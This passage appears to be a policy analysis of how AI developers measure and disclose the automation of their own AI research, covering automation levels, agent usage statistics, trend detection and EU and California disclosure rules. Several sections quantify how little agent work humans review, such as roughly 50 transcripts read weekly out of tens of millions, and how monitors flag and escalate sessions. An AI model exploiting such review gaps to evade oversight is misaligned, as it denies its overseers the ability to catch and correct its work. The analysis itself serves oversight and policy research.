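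The proposal takes its name from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks and skills they involve. Economists use it to study automation, but its descriptions are too vague for AI research. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI therefore wrote more than 60 narrower tasks and grouped them into the six phases that OpenAI uses. The "run" phase, for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining the hardware and keeping models available to users. Denain and colleagues split a task in two whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times.

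They then graded each task by automation level, from AL0 to AL5. The examples below are invented and all concern an overnight training run.

| Level | AI's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | None | An engineer watches the charts alone |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional convenience | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI lists unusual readings, and the engineer checks each one and makes the repairs |
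| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | AI diagnoses a fault and writes a repair, and the engineer decides whether to use it |
| AL4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy, then approves its repairs in the morning |
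| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Agents watch and repair every run themselves |

Epoch AI calls the grades "quite subjective". AL3 and AL4 are especially hard to tell apart, because a person can correct the work at both levels and the difference is mostly in how detailed the instructions are. The task list also reflects how people do research today. Human researchers write memos to tell each other what they found, but agents may share results in other ways. If they do, memo-writing would no longer be worth grading.

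### Anthropic's figures

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press explain that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Pistillo and colleagues also cite the company's figures that more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above and that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. Together, these figures imply that 26% of the work was at AL4 ("leads"), at least 64% was at AL3 ("collaborates") and less than 10% was at AL2 or below. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

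Percentages like these depend on how a company samples its work, how much weight it gives each task and who does the grading. Suppose AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks a company examines. If those 26 would each take a person one hour and the other 74 would each take four, AI leads 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the hours. Grading also matters because much of Anthropic's work is at AL3, one level below "leads". If a more generous grader moved a fifth of that work up a level, the share of Anthropic's work that AI leads would rise from 26% to about 39%.

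Anthropic describes its figures as a snapshot and expects them to shift if companies agree to slow down. It also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations to monitor these metrics, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### OpenAI's figures

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and by November for 5.7. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the August figure means 24.8 hours of combined running time, including helper agents that other agents start, for each eight-hour human day. By the same arithmetic, the November figure means 45.6 hours.

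Agent use is very uneven. In August, according to OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. A few people running very large numbers of agents could therefore greatly raise a ratio for the whole organization.

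OpenAI also reports how often agents succeed at different kinds of task. Udinmwen gives a success rate of 79% for checks on training runs, but a failure rate of 75% for complex coding of inference software, which runs finished models. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. These differences show a regulator which steps of research still depend on people, and an overall average would hide them.

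For its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. These exclusions can substantially change the success rate. If 60 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The data also covered most, but not all, of the organization's agent use.

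OpenAI's November report has sections on how researchers spend their time, what agents cost relative to human labor, how many lines of code change and how many experiments run. Several of these match rows in Larkfield's report. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that neither OpenAI's metrics nor Anthropic's cover whether staff understand the work that AI produces. The paper considers OpenAI's count of human interventions the closest substitute, though that count would not distinguish a researcher who spots a flaw in the code from one who just asks the agent to try again.

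### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Figures from other developers are more scattered. Bodkin and colleagues include Google among the companies that report AI writing at least 75% of their new code. Elon Musk said humans were less and less "in the loop" at xAI but gave no figure. Google and Meta gave METR information in confidence, so outsiders can use only what METR is able to publish.

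Developers that release their models' weights have sometimes disclosed more about training runs than about the research behind them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the full training of its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which it priced at $5.576 million. The company said these figures excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, a category that would include automated architecture search.

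The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main models, including how they built them and how people use them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were included for the first time. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers found companies especially secretive about the data and computing used for training.

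The average may have fallen partly because the researchers added new indicators and companies between the two editions. The index measures openness about finished models, so a high score doesn't mean that a company reports how much of its research is done by AI. But the low scores for disclosing training compute suggest that training times will be hard to interpret.

### Code and work

The companies' figures often look as if they describe the same thing.

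| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Over 90% of merged code | 75% or more of new code |
| Agents at work | About 30,000 at once | 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday |
| Autonomy | 26% of work at "leads" | Success rates by type of task, without automation levels |
| Human review | About 50 transcripts read per week | 0.001% to 0.01% of coding-agent sessions escalated |

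The first possible mistake is to compare a share of code with a share of work. Google's 75% is a share of code and Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work, so the two figures don't show that Google has automated about three times as much of its research. Anthropic's share of code is over 90%, which is above Google's minimum of 75%. The 26% is lower because it covers all research, including choosing what to study and interpreting results, and counts only work that AI leads.

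A team could have AI write all of its code without AI leading any of the work. Suppose a researcher specifies every function, an agent writes each one, and the researcher tests them and fits them together. The work is at AL3, though AI wrote 100% of the code. If the researcher instead asks for a finished experiment and approves the result, the work is at AL4, but AI's share of the code is still 100%. That figure therefore can't show the move from AL3 to AL4, which is the change that matters most for oversight.

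People's habits may also change without affecting the figure. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A colleague who reads every line could still report the same percentage of AI-written code as Selsam.

Even two figures for the share of code written by agents may not be comparable. "Merged" code has passed into a company's main code base, while "new" code might include drafts that nobody kept. If agents write longer programs than people would, their share of lines also tends to look larger. A standard could fix this by requiring companies to count merged lines, exclude automatically generated files, and state how they decide who wrote a line that a person and an agent both edited.

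### Running time and autonomy

Agent-workdays and automation levels are also easy to confuse. One agent that spends eight hours on a research project and asks for approval at the end is working at AL4. Eight agents that each spend an hour filling in functions under a researcher's close direction are working at AL3. Both cases add up to one agent-workday.

Success rates don't reveal the level of automation either. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. A task counts as a success whether the agent finishes it alone or after ten detailed corrections. To turn OpenAI's figures into automation levels, a reader would need to know how much direction people gave in each case.

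Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents is no easier to convert. If all of them ran around the clock, they would log 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day. If they spent 80% of that time waiting for people, as Claude sessions at Anthropic do, only 18,000 of those would be active. A reader would then have to divide either number by the size of Anthropic's research staff, counted the way OpenAI counts its own.

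A second scale is also in use at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues describe the "steps of AI adoption" by Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Cherny put Anthropic on step 3, where agents do the development and people intervene only for exceptions, and moving toward step 4, where AI also starts most of the agents. That makes Anthropic sound more autonomous than saying most of its work is at AL3, under close human direction. Both descriptions could be fair if Cherny's is mainly about software development and the 26% covers all of AI research, but a regulator who saw only one would form a very different impression depending on which one it was.

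### Fifty transcripts a week

The figures on human review differ by the largest factors and are the most likely to mislead. Anthropic does not publish the total number of agent transcripts (records of what an agent did in a session), so Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from other figures. The company's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. If 100,000 is 0.2% of the total, there are 50 million transcripts a week. If it is 0.1%, there are 100 million. People read about 50:

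50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%

50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005%

Reviewers therefore read about one transcript in every one to two million. Software first filters and summarizes the flagged transcripts, so the 50 they read are not a random sample. This small number could still include the worst cases if the software filters well. But Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarizing and human review steps.

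The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It combines figures from the company's September metrics and its August risk report, which may describe slightly different periods. It also counts only dedicated safety review. An engineer who reads an agent's code before using it isn't part of the 50, so the share of agents' work that some person looks at is probably much higher.

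OpenAI's figure, from March 2026, describes an earlier stage of the process. The company's reporting implies that its monitoring system escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions for review. This rate depends partly on how sensitive the monitor is and how often agents misbehave. It doesn't show how many cases a person read, or how carefully.

Suppose agents run 10 million sessions, the monitor escalates 1,000, and reviewers have time to read 200. The escalation rate is 0.01%, but the reading rate is 0.002%. If the company adjusts the monitor so that it escalates twice as many sessions, without hiring more reviewers, the escalation rate doubles but reviewers still read only 200 sessions.

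Either company can look stricter, depending on which figures are compared. OpenAI's escalation rate is 10 to 200 times as high as the share of transcripts that people read at Anthropic, but Anthropic's monitors flag a share 10 to 200 times as high as OpenAI's escalation rate. Neither comparison shows which company's people check more of the agents' work. A usable report would give separate counts of the sessions run, flagged, escalated and read by a person over the same month. It would also define a session, because one company might record a day of an agent's work as a single transcript and another might split it into 50.

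These counts would also show how much spare capacity the reviewers have. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read them all. A company would surely assign more reviewers in an emergency, but outsiders can't tell how many it could add or how quickly.

Open-source projects allow a more consistent comparison because their code and discussions are public. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower for accounts that automated agents used. The decline could partly mean that the code was longer or needed less discussion. Still, anyone can repeat the count for another project using the same definition, which isn't possible with the companies' internal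 figures.

### An average that falls while a loop closes

Anthropic reports its automation levels only for its work as a whole. A company-wide share does not show whether AI leads a particular line of research from start to finish, and it can even fall while AI takes over that line.

Suppose a company has ten lines of research, each with five equal steps: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the result. In spring, AI leads the coding and running in every line, which makes 20 of the 50 steps, or 40%. Over the summer the company becomes more cautious, and AI now leads only the coding in nine of the lines. In the tenth, which improves the data used to train new models, AI leads all five steps. That makes 9 + 5 = 14 steps, or 28%.

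The company could truthfully announce that AI's share had fallen from 40% to 28%. Yet in one line of research, agents now choose the questions, run the experiments and interpret the results, and the output feeds into the company's next model. People still supervise and approve the work, but they no longer lead any step where they would naturally notice the research going in a strange direction.

One Anthropic project cited by Pistillo and colleagues came close to this. Agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction. In the example above, agents would be doing four of the five steps. Publishing the levels for each line of research would reveal such cases, though a company with a secret project might reasonably want to give the breakdown only to a regulator.

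### Fast but selective

One clear advantage of voluntary reporting is speed. Epoch AI published its tasks and levels on June 17, 2026. OpenAI was using the tasks by September 6, and Anthropic was using the levels later that month. A legislature or an international standards body would be very unlikely to agree on a vocabulary in three months. The companies also had practical reasons to adopt Epoch AI's list, which was ready, free and more precise than anything they had used in public before.

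A similar exchange is under way on pretraining loss. When OpenAI published its loss curve, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, who replied within weeks, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore make its models much better at research without moving the curve. Two companies' curves can be compared point for point only if both measure loss on the same text.

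Companies that choose what to report can also include things a fixed list would probably miss. In August OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model, for security reasons. It disclosed that over the following week computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply the total fell by only about 2%. For anyone planning limits on AI development, this is valuable evidence that restricting one model may simply move the computing to another.

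The weakness of voluntary reporting is that companies choose what outsiders see. OpenAI reports success rates for each type of task but not automation levels, while Anthropic reports automation levels only for the company as a whole. If each published both, readers could use the existing shared list to compare them task by task. Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither company has said at what value of any of these metrics it would limit automation.

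Companies also choose when to disclose. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public, when it had an obvious interest in how investors saw its progress. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a company with less flattering data could wait. Outsiders otherwise depend on occasional reports. In October 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered one on companies' efforts to build self-improving AI, which TIME described as "a rare look" at that work.

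Outside assessments don't fully solve the problem either. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, and Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check on how much computing the company devotes to safety was dropped partway through. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but other experts, who might have read it differently, can't see it.

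## Why is it hard to detect a trend without a common standard?

To find out whether AI development is speeding up, a regulator needs the same quantity measured in the same way several times before and several times after the suspected change. Published figures rarely meet this requirement, and a reader who treats them as a single series can see a jump that never happened.

In August 2026, for example, IFP wrote that AI's capabilities in software engineering were doubling roughly every seven months. In November, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that capabilities were doubling roughly every four months. Seven months was METR's original estimate for time horizons, while four is close to the rate for recent models on METR's revised tasks. The two figures therefore don't show that growth sped up sharply in those three months.

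A company can also create a false trend by changing one word in a staff survey. METR (2026) distinguishes how much faster AI makes people from how much more valuable it makes their work, and argues that answers about speed probably overstate the gain in value. Suppose staff say that AI makes them three times as fast but their work only 1.5 times as valuable. If the company reported value one year and speed the next, the figure it reported would double even if staff gave the same answers both years.

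Combining companies' revenues can also make growth seem to accelerate when no company is growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth therefore sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, and would have done so even if both companies had kept growing at the same rates. The industry-wide aggregates that some proposals recommend for confidential reporting could mislead a regulator in the same way.

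Selective publication can hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 at the start of 2025, 110 a year later and 130 a year after that, so its yearly gain has doubled from 10 points to 20. If the company keeps the 130-point model private and releases one that scores 120, the public sees a gain of 10 points in both years.

Important cases can also go missing when nobody intends to mislead. METR (2026) reported on its second study of whether AI tools speed up programmers. The data lacked the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most, and probably the most active AI users too. METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was likely to be a lower bound. The second study also paid programmers $50 an hour instead of $150, so comparing the two results wouldn't show how much the tools had improved.

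### How many reports does it take?

Even honest figures on a fixed measure contain noise. Suppose a company's capability score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and its growth doubles from 10 points a year to 20. A regulator fits one straight line to the reports from the year before the change and another to those from the year after, then subtracts the first slope from the second. The standard error of each slope, roughly its typical distance from the true value, is

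SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, tᵢ is the time of each report in years, and t̄ is the average of those times.

Four reports spaced three months apart fall 0.375 and 0.125 years on either side of their average date. The sum of squares is 2 × (0.375² + 0.125²) = 0.3125, and its square root is 0.559, so the standard error of each slope is 3 / 0.559, or about 5.4 points a year. The errors of the two slopes combine to √(5.4² + 5.4²), or about 7.6. The true change of 10 points is only 1.3 times that error, and a typical 95% range would run from about −5 to 25, so the regulator couldn't rule out a slowdown.

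| Reports | Standard error of the change | True change, in standard errors | Chance of passing the usual 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four a year from one company | 7.6 | 1.3 | 26% |
| Twelve a year from one company | 4.3 | 2.3 | 65% |
| Four a year from one company, with half the noise | 3.8 | 2.6 | 75% |
| Four a year from each of four companies, averaged | 3.8 | 2.6 | 75% |

Halving the noise helps detect a trend slightly more than tripling the number of reports does. Averaging reports from four companies helps as much as halving the noise if all four speed up equally, but the average is meaningful only if they all report the same quantity, which is a strong statistical argument for a common standard.

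The formula assumes that the noise is independent from one report to the next and always the same size, that growth is steady within each year, and that the regulator knows beforehand when the change happened. Real data would usually not meet all these assumptions. If a company has only four new models a year but reports every month, the three reports on each model will largely repeat the same error. A regulator who searches for the date that gives the biggest change will also find false accelerations more often. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage, such as computing power, will seem to accelerate unless the regulator first converts it to a logarithmic scale.

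### An unannounced change of method

Now suppose growth stays at 10 points a year. Halfway through the second year, the company switches to a version of the test that gives every model 6 more points, and doesn't mention it. A line fitted to that year's four reports would rise by 19.6 points a year, so growth would seem to have almost doubled.

More frequent reports would make this mistake more convincing. With monthly reports, the line would rise by 19.1 points a year, and the false change of 9.1 points would be 2.1 standard errors, just enough to count as statistically significant. An unannounced switch can also hide a real change. If growth had doubled to 20 points a year and the new test were 6 points harder, the four reports would show growth of only 10.4 points a year.

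Announcing the switch would let the regulator estimate the size of the jump from the reports, but there would be only two reports on each side of the switch, and the standard error of the change would rise from 7.6 to about 13. A better rule would require the company to run both versions of the test on the same models, which would measure the jump directly.

Careful researchers revise their published figures too. Epoch AI once gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on its capabilities index, but in the September 2026 data the score is 153.06. Epoch AI publishes all the models' scores together, so readers can calculate growth from a single version of the index. They couldn't do that with figures scattered across several years of company announcements.

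### Has progress sped up recently?

IFP describes a disagreement about recent AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models started a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, which seems to support Anthropic. However, the three results come from different models and periods.

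Epoch AI looks at the models, from any developer, that had the highest score on its public index when they were released. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the record rose by 6 points a year. Since the first of them appeared in September 2024, it has risen by a steady 14 points a year. On this measure, progress accelerated sharply in 2024 and has not accelerated since. The newer trend is based on only 13 models, none of which is a Mythos model.

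In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The fourth had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which left little chance of detecting an acceleration. The other three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so there may not have been the same acceleration in other kinds of work.

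METR used Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got a wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, by varying its method, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

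Epoch AI's published scores let readers check how much the choice of models and dates matters. The table below roughly follows METR's two periods. The earlier one runs from February 29, 2024, to October 7, 2025, and the later one starts on that last date. Each figure is the best score's growth in points per year.

| Models counted | Earlier period | Later period, ending June 9, 2026 | Later period, ending August 13, 2026 |
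|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 14.8 | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| Anthropic only | 12.7 | 23.2 | 18.3 |

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which set a new record. If the later period ends that day, growth across all developers was about a quarter faster than before. If it ends on August 13, the latest release date in the data, growth was no faster than before, because nobody broke the record between those dates. Fixed reporting dates would stop anyone from choosing the end date that gives the result they prefer.

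Anthropic's own models improved faster whichever date is used, by a factor of 1.8 or 1.4. In October 2025 its best model was about three points behind the record, and by June 2026 it held the record. Part of its gain came from catching up, so Anthropic could have accelerated while the industry's best score kept rising at about the same pace. These figures are rough because the recent scores are uncertain by about three points either way.

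METR's own estimate also fell, to 1.4, when it included other developers' models. METR considered two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the catching up wasn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a poor standard for judging Anthropic's progress.

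The steeper Mythos line remains unconfirmed because Epoch AI's data contain no Mythos model. METR returned to public models on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Capabilities can improve quickly at a steady pace, so this finding doesn't resolve the disagreement.

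### Four models that fit the same facts

Even if people agreed completely about the past, they would still disagree about the future. Participants at the CSET workshop repeatedly misunderstood each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four of these pictures.

| Model | What AI takes over | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of the work, with bottlenecks soon overcome | Research speeds up by perhaps 20% at first, then 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold |
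| Fizzle | A growing share of the work | Research yields too little to keep the acceleration going, and capabilities level off early |
| Bottleneck | Some tasks, but never all | The remaining human tasks hold the pace down, as in Amdahl's law |
| Expanding pie | Old tasks, while progress keeps requiring new ones that only people can do | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

At Larkfield, the invented developer, AI leads far more tasks than in 2025 and researchers get from ideas to results sooner, which fits all four views. Someone who expects an explosion would see its early stages, while someone who expects a fizzle would see a burst of easy gains. A believer in bottlenecks would say that AI had taken the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and a believer in the expanding pie would ask what new work Larkfield's researchers had taken on.

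Toner and colleagues give an example of how each side explains away contrary evidence. At the time of the workshop, the best models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. Similarly, if nobody has yet run into a major bottleneck, there may be none, or it may come later.

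The expanding-pie model predicts that people will keep moving into new kinds of work. A standard could test this, but a fixed list of research tasks would miss it. If AI led every task on a 2025 list but researchers spent their days on ten tasks that weren't on it, the company would report full automation. A standard should therefore require companies to keep the old list for comparison and report new tasks separately, along with the time people spend on them.

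### Measures that move late

Toner and colleagues expect benchmark scores to change early, because AI can usually do a task before companies rely on it for that task. Information about how companies use AI changes later. Hiring may change especially late, since agents could sideline researchers before a company changed how many it employed.

Suppose a research cycle has 20 tasks. Agents lead 19 of them and finish those in a total of 10 hours. A person then takes 40 hours to do the last task, deciding which experiments to run next. If an agent takes over that decision and needs one hour, the cycle falls from 50 hours to 11 and runs about 4.5 times as fast. The share of tasks that AI leads rises only from 95% to 100%. The share of code that AI writes doesn't change, and capability scores won't improve until the faster research has produced a better model, perhaps months later.

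A report on iteration time would show the change sooner, but only after the company had completed some of the faster cycles. A permission list would show it on the day the company let the agent decide, which is a good reason to require an extra report when permissions change, as Larkfield's template does.

Benchmarks may also give little warning of this last step. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder from engineering, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and warn that there may be little data on the highest tasks until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest timing how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

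Detection takes time as well. In the earlier example, even if the regulator knew the old growth rate exactly, it would need five quarterly reports or nine monthly ones before a doubling reached two standard errors. A much larger acceleration would be detectable far sooner but would leave less time to respond. In their article on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half if returns to research stayed at their estimated levels and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, less than half the time between quarterly reports.

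### Aren't public benchmarks enough?

A skeptic could argue that detecting a trend doesn't require a reporting standard, because anyone can test a released model. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration without confidential data, its scores cover many developers, and other researchers can repeat its calculations. A company can't change the definition of someone else's index, and public test results don't depend on how each company counts research tasks. For measuring the pace of public progress, public testing is probably better than anything companies now report about themselves.

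However, outsiders can test only the models they can use. Mythos is missing from Epoch AI's data, and a company that successfully automated its research would have more reason to keep its best model to itself. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, finds that tests meant to challenge AI for years are now mastered within months. Once most models score close to 100% on a test, it can't show whether they are improving faster, so even an index like Epoch AI's needs a supply of new, harder tests.

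It is also hard to tell from benchmarks why scores improved. According to Lorica, access to internal data made METR confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. No public benchmark could have supported that conclusion. Even so, METR was partly guessing when it estimated how much of the speed-up was due to AI, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

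A sensible standard would therefore have companies run the same existing public benchmarks on their best internal models at fixed dates.

### Questions that shared data could answer

Within a year or two, such reports could show whether a company's models were improving faster than before, and whether its competitors' were too. Readers could tell whether the whole industry was accelerating or one company was catching up, and could separate the effect of more computing power from that of better use of it.

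They could also narrow the argument over how much AI helps researchers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as code written before 2025. Anthropic could test this assumption by reporting how often the newer code has defects and how much of it remains after six months.

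Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the current effect of AI on productivity a "particularly tractable" point of disagreement. Its author would expect advanced AI substantially sooner if the effect turned out to be much larger than they think, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the effect turned out to be smaller than those people think. Evidence about the effect could therefore change some people's forecasts, provided that everyone means the same thing by productivity.

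Nobody knows whether the experiments needed to improve AI must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues explain that if they must, an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible. Several years of computing data on the size of experiments, the size of training runs and the gains from each could provide much better evidence than the limited data available now.

Past data can't rule out a bottleneck that AI research hasn't reached yet, or prove that a bottleneck will keep limiting progress. Faster progress inside AI companies also wouldn't show how quickly AI could transform other fields. Toner and colleagues point out that AI good enough to automate AI research might still need large amounts of new data, or slow physical experiments, to do useful work in biology or manufacturing. Even with excellent reports from every developer, a regulator could know that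 AI research had doubled in speed but have to decide what to do without knowing whether the speed would double again.

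## Which existing laws and codes come closest?

The European Union's rules come closest to a disclosure standard for AI research automation. The AI Act and its code of practice cover a model's architecture, the reasons for its design and the time it took to train. California comes closest on internal deployment, because large developers there regularly send summaries of the risks to the state. But none of the laws and codes described below requires a company to report how many designs a search program tested, how many edits an agent made to itself or how long its experiments take.

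### The EU's documentation form

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists the required contents, including "the architecture and number of parameters", "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and the computation and time used in training.

A company could comply without mentioning architecture search. Larkfield, the invented developer, tested 900 designs in a quarter and adopted one. Its EU documentation could describe the new layers and explain that they process long documents with less computation. Both statements would be true, but a reader would probably assume that engineers had designed the layers. Larkfield could also leave out the 60,000 GPU-hours it spent on the search, because the annex covers the computation used to train the model, and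 899 of the designs never became part of that model.

The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes a standard form for this documentation. Companies use the form to report training time in both wall clock days (elapsed time) and hardware days (elapsed time multiplied by the number of processors). A 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs takes 90 wall clock days and 900,000 hardware days. With both numbers, a regulator can tell whether a run became shorter because the company used more processors.

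The company also has to describe the period it measures, but it can choose that period. If two companies each spend 70 days on pretraining and 30 on reinforcement learning, one could report 70 days and the other 100. A careful reader would notice the different descriptions but couldn't compare the figures without asking the first company how long reinforcement learning took. The form covers only one of the five development clocks, the full training run, plus the date of public release.

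The form is less useful for self-modification. It covers which models generated synthetic training data, so it would identify some of the earlier models used to make a new one. For the most powerful models, Annex XI also calls for an explanation of how software components feed into each other. That explanation might cover an agent's scaffold at the time of writing, but not the edits that produced it.

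### Reports on the most powerful models

The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls in this category. Companies that sign the chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models around the time of its release. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

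Charnock and colleagues quote the most relevant passage, Measure 7.1, which calls for a description of how the model has been and will be used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This is the closest any of these regimes comes to the lineage field in a self-modification report. Under it, a company whose model writes training tasks for its successor should disclose that. However, they point out that the code doesn't specify what information about internal deployment the company should disclose. A statement such as "We use the model to support research and engineering" might therefore be enough.

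Measure 7.1 also mainly covers what a model has done, and less which models helped to make it. Suppose a company uses model M internally from January to June, mostly to write the code and choose the experiments for model N, then releases N but never M. The report on N has to describe how N has been used to develop other models and, in general terms, how the company developed N. If M had generated training data, the documentation form should name M. But M wrote code and chose experiments instead, so the company might describe N's training in detail without mentioning M.

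The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. When the Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025, Meta had declined to sign and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still follow the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways, so their documents may not use the form's units.

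### What the EU can check

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

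These powers are strong, but the Commission can use them only to enforce duties in the Act. It could probably ask Larkfield how it arrived at its new layers, since the required documentation includes the reasons for design choices. It would have a weaker case for demanding median experiment times, which the Act doesn't mention. The public sees little of this information. The technical documentation goes to the AI Office on request, a shorter version goes to companies that build products on the model, and officials have to protect trade secrets.

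The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts the model on the market or into service, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. According to its preamble, a company's purely internal use of its own model shouldn't trigger the duties on general-purpose models if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

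A developer could argue that its internal research agents fall under these exemptions. The Commission could reply that an agent that helps build a commercial model is essential to the product. It could add that, according to the same passage of the preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to choose between them.

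The Act also may not reach internal deployments outside the EU, according to the CSET workshop report, and most frontier developers do much of their research in the United States. In the example of models M and N, the Commission would clearly have authority over N once the company sold it in Europe, but its authority over M would be uncertain throughout the six months M was doing the research.

### California's summaries of internal risk

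California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

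They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. According to the bill's official digest, these summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations. The maximum is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU's.

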